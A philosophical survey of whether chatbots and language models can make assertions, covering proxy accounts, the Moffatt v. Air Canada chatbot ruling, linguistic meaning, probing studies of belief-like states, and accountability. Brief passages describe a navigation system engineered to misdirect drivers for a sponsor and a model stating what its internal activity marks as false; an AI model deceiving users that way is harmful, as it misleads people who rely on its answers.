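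Bernard Williams argued that a simple talking machine cannot be insincere, because if its output does not match its internal state, it has merely broken down. Nickel replies with the example of a navigation system whose engineers have taken money from a coffee retailer to send drivers past its shops. When the system misstates the fastest route, it is working as its engineers intended. Nickel counts the message as insincere whether or not the machine has beliefs, because the dishonesty lies in its design.

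Green and Michel complain that Nickel describes existing systems as speech actants to a limited degree in one place and to a substantial degree in another, although nothing can promise or assert to a degree. The complaint is only partly fair, because Nickel mainly applies degrees to how much a system contributes to a message's content. Nickel traces the message's force to whoever is responsible for the message, such as the company that uses the system.

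Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, call the verbal output of machines "quasi-assertion". They want to recognise that people learn from this output, but without treating machines as human, since machines make different kinds of mistakes and lack moral worth, among other differences. But they also ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it and not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing from both. Green and Michel object that if the computer's announcement is an assertion, the separate notion of quasi-assertion is unnecessary. They also argue that someone who thinks assertion requires intentions will not accept that the two announcements are the same kind of act just because they have the same function.

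### Who owes the listener an answer?

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025) that the proxy view fails for more sophisticated chatbots. A speaker who asserts or promises something takes on an obligation to a particular listener, who can hold the speaker to account in a way that strangers usually cannot. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that learns from its owner. The assistant promises to buy a new product when the product goes on sale, but doesn't. Amazon can check whether the software is working properly, but it cannot tell the owner why the assistant failed, and it sold the device on the understanding that it would make mistakes while learning. Löhr concludes that nobody can answer for the broken promise. People must either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or accept that chatbots do not really speak.

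That the commitment is owed to a particular person does not rule out Amazon's owing it, since companies owe things to individual customers all the time. Löhr's stronger point is that Amazon can neither predict nor control what a learning system will say. But a company can be responsible for what its receptionist tells visitors, even though it cannot predict everything she will say. A customer who asks "How do you know?" is asking for grounds for the claim, and Amazon can look for those grounds, or retract the claim, without knowing how its machine arrived at it.

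A gap is more likely when a company refuses to take responsibility. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. Nickel had imagined an airline disowning agreements made by its automated ticket seller because they did not reflect the airline's intentions. Nine years later, a real airline's chatbot led to a similar dispute, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

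### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt booked flights on that basis. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

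Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal considered the chatbot part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently misrepresented its policy. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

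The tribunal did not have to decide whether Air Canada had asserted that customers could apply after travelling, because a company can negligently misrepresent something without anyone having meant to say it. Whether Air Canada did assert this depends partly on how the chatbot worked, which the airline did not explain. If an employee had written the reply in advance, it was a recorded assertion, and the airline was wrong about its own policy.

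If the chatbot composed the reply itself, the reply could still be the airline's assertion even though it contradicted the airline's policy. A human agent who misread the policy and told Moffatt the same thing would have asserted it on the airline's behalf, because answering such questions was her job. Ludwig allows a principal to disavow a spokesperson who clearly contradicts her instructions, and Air Canada did admit that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but only after Moffatt had relied on them and flown.

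The more serious difficulty is that there may have been nobody to make the assertion. Nothing in the decision suggests that the chatbot had beliefs or objectives, so the repaired version of Green and Michel's argument does not apply to it. The airline's staff had openly deployed the chatbot to answer questions, but none of them had overtly made this claim. So Air Canada was in much the same position as Green's customer who clicks "pay now" by accident. The airline was committed to what the chatbot told Moffatt and had to answer for it, but probably had not asserted it.

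## Whether language models can assert

A general-purpose chatbot often has no obvious principal. The company that runs it does not see its answers before the user does and may not endorse them. If such a chatbot asserts anything, it probably has to do so on its own behalf. To assert something, it must also produce meaningful words, and some philosophers deny that it does.

A chatbot's answers come from a language model, a program that first learns to predict the next piece of text by training on a vast collection of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as helpful and honest.

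### Meaning without intention

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green argues that these models use words with their usual meaning. Phatic acts require only sensitivity to grammar, and there is strong evidence that the models acquire sophisticated grammatical competence. Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and produce real sentences. He takes no stand on whether they understand language, which locutionary acts would require, or whether they perform illocutionary acts such as asserting.

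Green criticises a 2021 article in which Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They pointed out that no communicative intent lies behind a model's text, and on Green's reading they inferred that the text has no meaning. He objects that this confuses speaker meaning with linguistic meaning. Without communicative intent, a model may mean nothing by its words, but the words can still have a meaning in the language, just as "crepuscular" means active at dawn and dusk even though most English speakers don't know the word.

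Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make the disputed assumption a premise of their argument. They hold that a model's output could have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention were present, and that models cannot plausibly have them. Green's Swahili example does not settle the matter, because someone who repeats a Swahili sentence without understanding it still intends to speak Swahili, and a critic could say that this intention gives the words their meaning.

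A car park display is a better example for Green. The display has no intentions, yet the words "The car park is full" on it are an English sentence that can be false. If a critic replies that the sentence gets its meaning from the people who designed the display, the same explanation would make a chatbot's sentences meaningful, since its designers also intend it to produce English. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly appeals to design intention to explain how a model's names can refer.

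In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch uses Saul Kripke's causal theory of names to argue that language models' words have meaning. On this theory, "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers leads back to the occasion when he was named. A person joins the chain by intending to use the name as earlier speakers did, so someone who hears it and gives it to a pet aardvark does not join. Koch assumes that models have no intentions, but he argues that training can take the place of this intention because it builds models to apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from.

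In his reply to Koch, Green reaches a similar conclusion but doubts that models use words as people do. Models learn from statistical patterns, which is apparently not how people learn, and a model without perception cannot look at a beach ball and describe it as red. This objection is not very strong, because Koch needs only the reference of words to stay the same. People who never saw Napoleon can refer to him, however they learned his name. Green's objection to the scope of Koch's argument is stronger. The argument covers names and words for kinds of thing, but not words such as "every", "not" and "might", whereas the argument from phatic acts covers every word a model can use grammatically.

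Neither argument shows that a model has asserted anything. Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer successfully and still produce falsehoods, and so turns from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability.

### Can a model be right, sincere and answerable?

Green's article does not apply liability, frankness and fidelity to language models, so doing that goes beyond what he says there. The three parts give different results for language models.

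Liability is the easiest condition for a model to meet, because on Green's principle it requires only that the model's sentences have the function of conveying information. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that models that have learned only to predict text do not produce sentences with the function of describing the world. Models further trained for correctness may do so. If such a model answers that a bridge is closed when it is open, the answer is wrong regardless of who runs the model.

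A language model can write a false sentence about a bridge in a short story without being wrong about any bridge. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, note that people who worry about chatbots "hallucinating" rely on this difference between fiction and other text, since they worry much less about false sentences in fiction.

Frankness requires a model to believe what it says, so it applies only to something that can have beliefs. Williams and Bayne describe a 2024 study of two LLaMA models by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who compiled sets of true and false statements and found directions in the models' internal activity that tracked which were true. When they shifted the activity along these directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The intervention matters because a pattern that merely correlated with truth might have no effect on what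 a model does.

The study bears most directly on one of Green and Michel's conditions for belief, that a system treat a representation as corresponding to how the world is. It provides less evidence about whether the models have the relevant concepts. A model that processes only text cannot tell a marble from a die by looking, but many current models also process images. Williams and Bayne add that people can partly understand a concept through its connections with other concepts, as blind people partly understand "red".

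They conclude that models probably have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". A sceptic could reply that the models track something close to truth, such as what people generally accept. Researchers could test this with statements that are true but widely disbelieved.

A model with beliefs could also fail to be frank, by producing a statement that its internal activity marks as false. This would be some evidence that models can assert, because Bernard Williams tied assertion to deciding whether to say what one believes. It would not be conclusive, since the mismatch might be a malfunction.

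Green and Michel also require communicative objectives. Williams and Bayne cite work by Todd and colleagues, who found internal states in models that correspond to tasks such as naming a country's capital or finding a word's opposite. The researchers could start or interrupt a task by altering these states. Williams and Bayne suggest that the states play part of the role of intentions. However, a state that makes a model name capitals may represent only something about words, and a communicative objective would also have to represent telling someone something.

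Fidelity is harder to assess, because it concerns what a speaker owes as well as what she does. Williams and Bayne observe that advanced chatbots defend and explain their claims, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and retract claims that turn out to be unsupported. This suggests that a chatbot can often do what fidelity requires, but it doesn't show that the chatbot owes anyone an answer. Similarly, Leighton holds in *Do LLMs Speak?* that models respond to norms but don't treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable.

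Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, treated one system's opening position as a set of commitments and tested how the system responded when they were challenged. Muhammad first made it use morally loaded terms, then stipulated a finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The system stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing its earlier claims. The result depends on Muhammad's interpretation of a single system's replies, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

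A more direct test would ask only "Are you sure?" after both correct and incorrect answers, which gives no new reason to retract. A speaker who met the demands of fidelity would defend the answers she could support and give up the others. If a model withdrew correct and incorrect answers equally readily, its retractions would not reflect its grounds for those answers.

A commitment also outlasts a conversation. According to Koch, most models do not add what users type to their training data, so a chatbot may have no record of what it said yesterday. Fidelity is still possible, since a user can show the chatbot its old answer and ask it to defend or retract that answer, just as a forgetful witness can retract a statement after reading it. But if the company has since replaced the model, the new model would be answering for another model's claim, so it is easier to hold the company to a commitment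 over time.

On Green's commitment account, a model that satisfied all three parts would still have to undertake them overtly to assert anything. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that models cannot understand causes, that understanding other minds requires understanding causes, and that models therefore cannot perform speech acts. Green could question the last step, because his Joan of Arc asserts without intending to change her accusers' minds. But she does intend her intention to be open to view, and it is unclear whether any model has such an intention.

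### Whether an asserter needs intentions or interests

Williams and Bayne cite Gubelmann among the philosophers who argue that models lack intentions and therefore do not assert. On this view, a model without intentions cannot act, so it cannot perform speech acts. This fits Green's view that nobody asserts inadvertently, but it rules out Green and Michel's proposal that objectives can replace intentions.

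Green and Michel can defend that proposal by asking what an intention would add. Assertion doesn't require confidence of success, since a person can assert something over a bad telephone line with little confidence that her message will get across. If an intention would add consciousness, Gubelmann's side needs to explain why asserting requires it. Until someone does, a model's lack of full intentions is not a decisive objection to machine assertion, though the model would still need objectives.

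Butlin and Viebahn accept that some models produce sentences with a descriptive function, which is close to accepting liability. But they also require an asserter to be open to sanctions from those it deals with. Williams and Bayne set out three conditions for this:

1. Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

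Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to their judgments. Butlin and Viebahn think current models fail the third condition because there is little reason to believe that they are conscious or care about anything. They illustrate the need for this condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. It meets the first two conditions but does not seem to assert anything.

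Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer also lacks many other features of asserters. It cannot explain its readings, it does not switch between different uses of language, and it has no beliefs. They suggest that if it gained these features, it would be less obvious that it could not assert at all.

This requirement goes beyond Green's account, in which a speaker must answer challenges but need not suffer if she fails. An untraceable prank caller loses no credibility, yet he can still assert something false. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is the kind of being that others can sanction, even if they cannot do so this time. The disagreement is therefore about whether something with no interests can owe an answer. Green's three parts do not mention interests, but his account of fidelity does not explain how something that cannot lose anything could have a duty.

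### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, makes a moral attitude necessary for assertion. Almotahari uses "assertion" for speech of the kind that, when all goes well, passes on knowledge by one person giving another her word. Such exchanges are cooperative, and Almotahari argues that cooperation requires "discursive respect". A speaker has discursive respect if she is disposed to give proper weight to what her partner wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. The argument is:

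1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models cannot have discursive respect.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. Anything that asserts must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best assertions do.
5. Anything able to do that must be able to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert.

Almotahari supports the second premise by comparing a friend with a chatbot. Someone who walks away while a friend is in mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it nothing. Almotahari holds that partners in a cooperative conversation must return each other's respect, because benefiting from that respect without returning it would be unfair. If chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them discursive respect in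 return, but users do not owe them this.

Green also holds that a speaker invites others to rely on her, since this is part of fidelity, but he does not require respect. Almotahari requires only the ability to speak cooperatively, so Joan of Arc's defiance of her accusers is not a counterexample. Liars can also assert, because they exploit an ability that they could use honestly.

The comparison with the browser tab is easier to resist. Almotahari suggests that people owe discursive respect only to beings that disrespect can harm, for instance by making them feel small. If so, closing the tab may be acceptable simply because the chatbot has no feelings to hurt. The chatbot could still be disposed to give full weight to what its users want to know. Almotahari would deny that this disposition is respect, because users have no duty to return it. But then the argument shows that models lack a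 certain moral standing, which Green's account does not obviously require of an asserter.

Almotahari also doubts that models understand what they produce, drawing on Michael Dummett's comparison between truth and winning at chess. Someone who learned to sort final positions into wins and other results without knowing that players try to win would not fully understand winning. Similarly, Almotahari argues, understanding truth involves knowing how to aim at it when speaking to others, which takes discursive respect. A model without that respect would not understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, so it is hard to see how it could know what the sentence means. If this is right, models could not perform locutionary acts, though they could still perform phatic acts, which require no understanding.

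### Degrees and kinds of assertion

Williams and Bayne think the arguments on both sides are too strong to dismiss. Chatbots produce informative sentences, switch between apparent assertions, questions and pretence, and respond to challenges. But it is doubtful whether they fully understand their words, have the right attitudes, grasp other people's minds or stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have only some of the features of asserters or have them only to a limited degree.

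They compare chatbots with toddlers. A child who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something like asserting, although she may only partly understand the word and has little sense of her reputation for honesty. She is on her way to asserting, as a child taking a few unsteady steps is on her way to walking. Green and Michel would reject the idea that assertion comes in degrees, as they did in Nickel's case.

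Green can still explain much of what Williams and Bayne have in mind. In his imagined history of assertion, an ursertion involves only liability, and a semisertion adds frankness. A chatbot could fully perform one of these simpler acts instead of asserting to some degree. This description is more precise because it specifies what a listener may expect. For example, she may call an ursertion wrong but may not demand reasons for it. Some borderline cases remain. If a model only partly believes what it states, it may be unclear whether the statement is a semisertion.

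Williams and Bayne also object that Green and Michel's version of the proxy view covers only machines that an organisation has deployed and whose statements it endorses. They use a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn against the view as well. A proxy who reads out a script makes no assertion of her own, while one who chooses her own words makes assertions about what her principal believes, and so needs the same mental abilities as any other asserter. Green and Michel can accept that RobotCop is the second kind of proxy, because they already credit it with beliefs and objectives. The dilemma is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the proxy view to show that existing chatbots assert without having minds.

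Fintan Mallory holds that people who talk to chatbots are engaged in a kind of make-believe. This explains why the exchanges feel like conversations without attributing any assertions to the machines. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. On Green's account, users might pretend that a chatbot is sincere, but a false answer that makes someone miss a train is a real error rather than part of the pretense.

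In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertoric force to different degrees, which explains why people feel that models can assert in one sense but not in another. He does not defend a single definition. Green's account could be one of these conceptions. On its belief version, the main question is whether a model can overtly express a belief, while on its commitment version the model must also be able to take on a duty to give reasons.

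Green has declined to choose between the two versions, so he has some reason to sympathize with Marsili's approach. But a user who has relied on a chatbot's false answer may want to know whether the chatbot, the company or nobody owes her reasons. Learning that the answer counts as an assertion on some conceptions will not help her until she knows which of them makes a speaker answerable.
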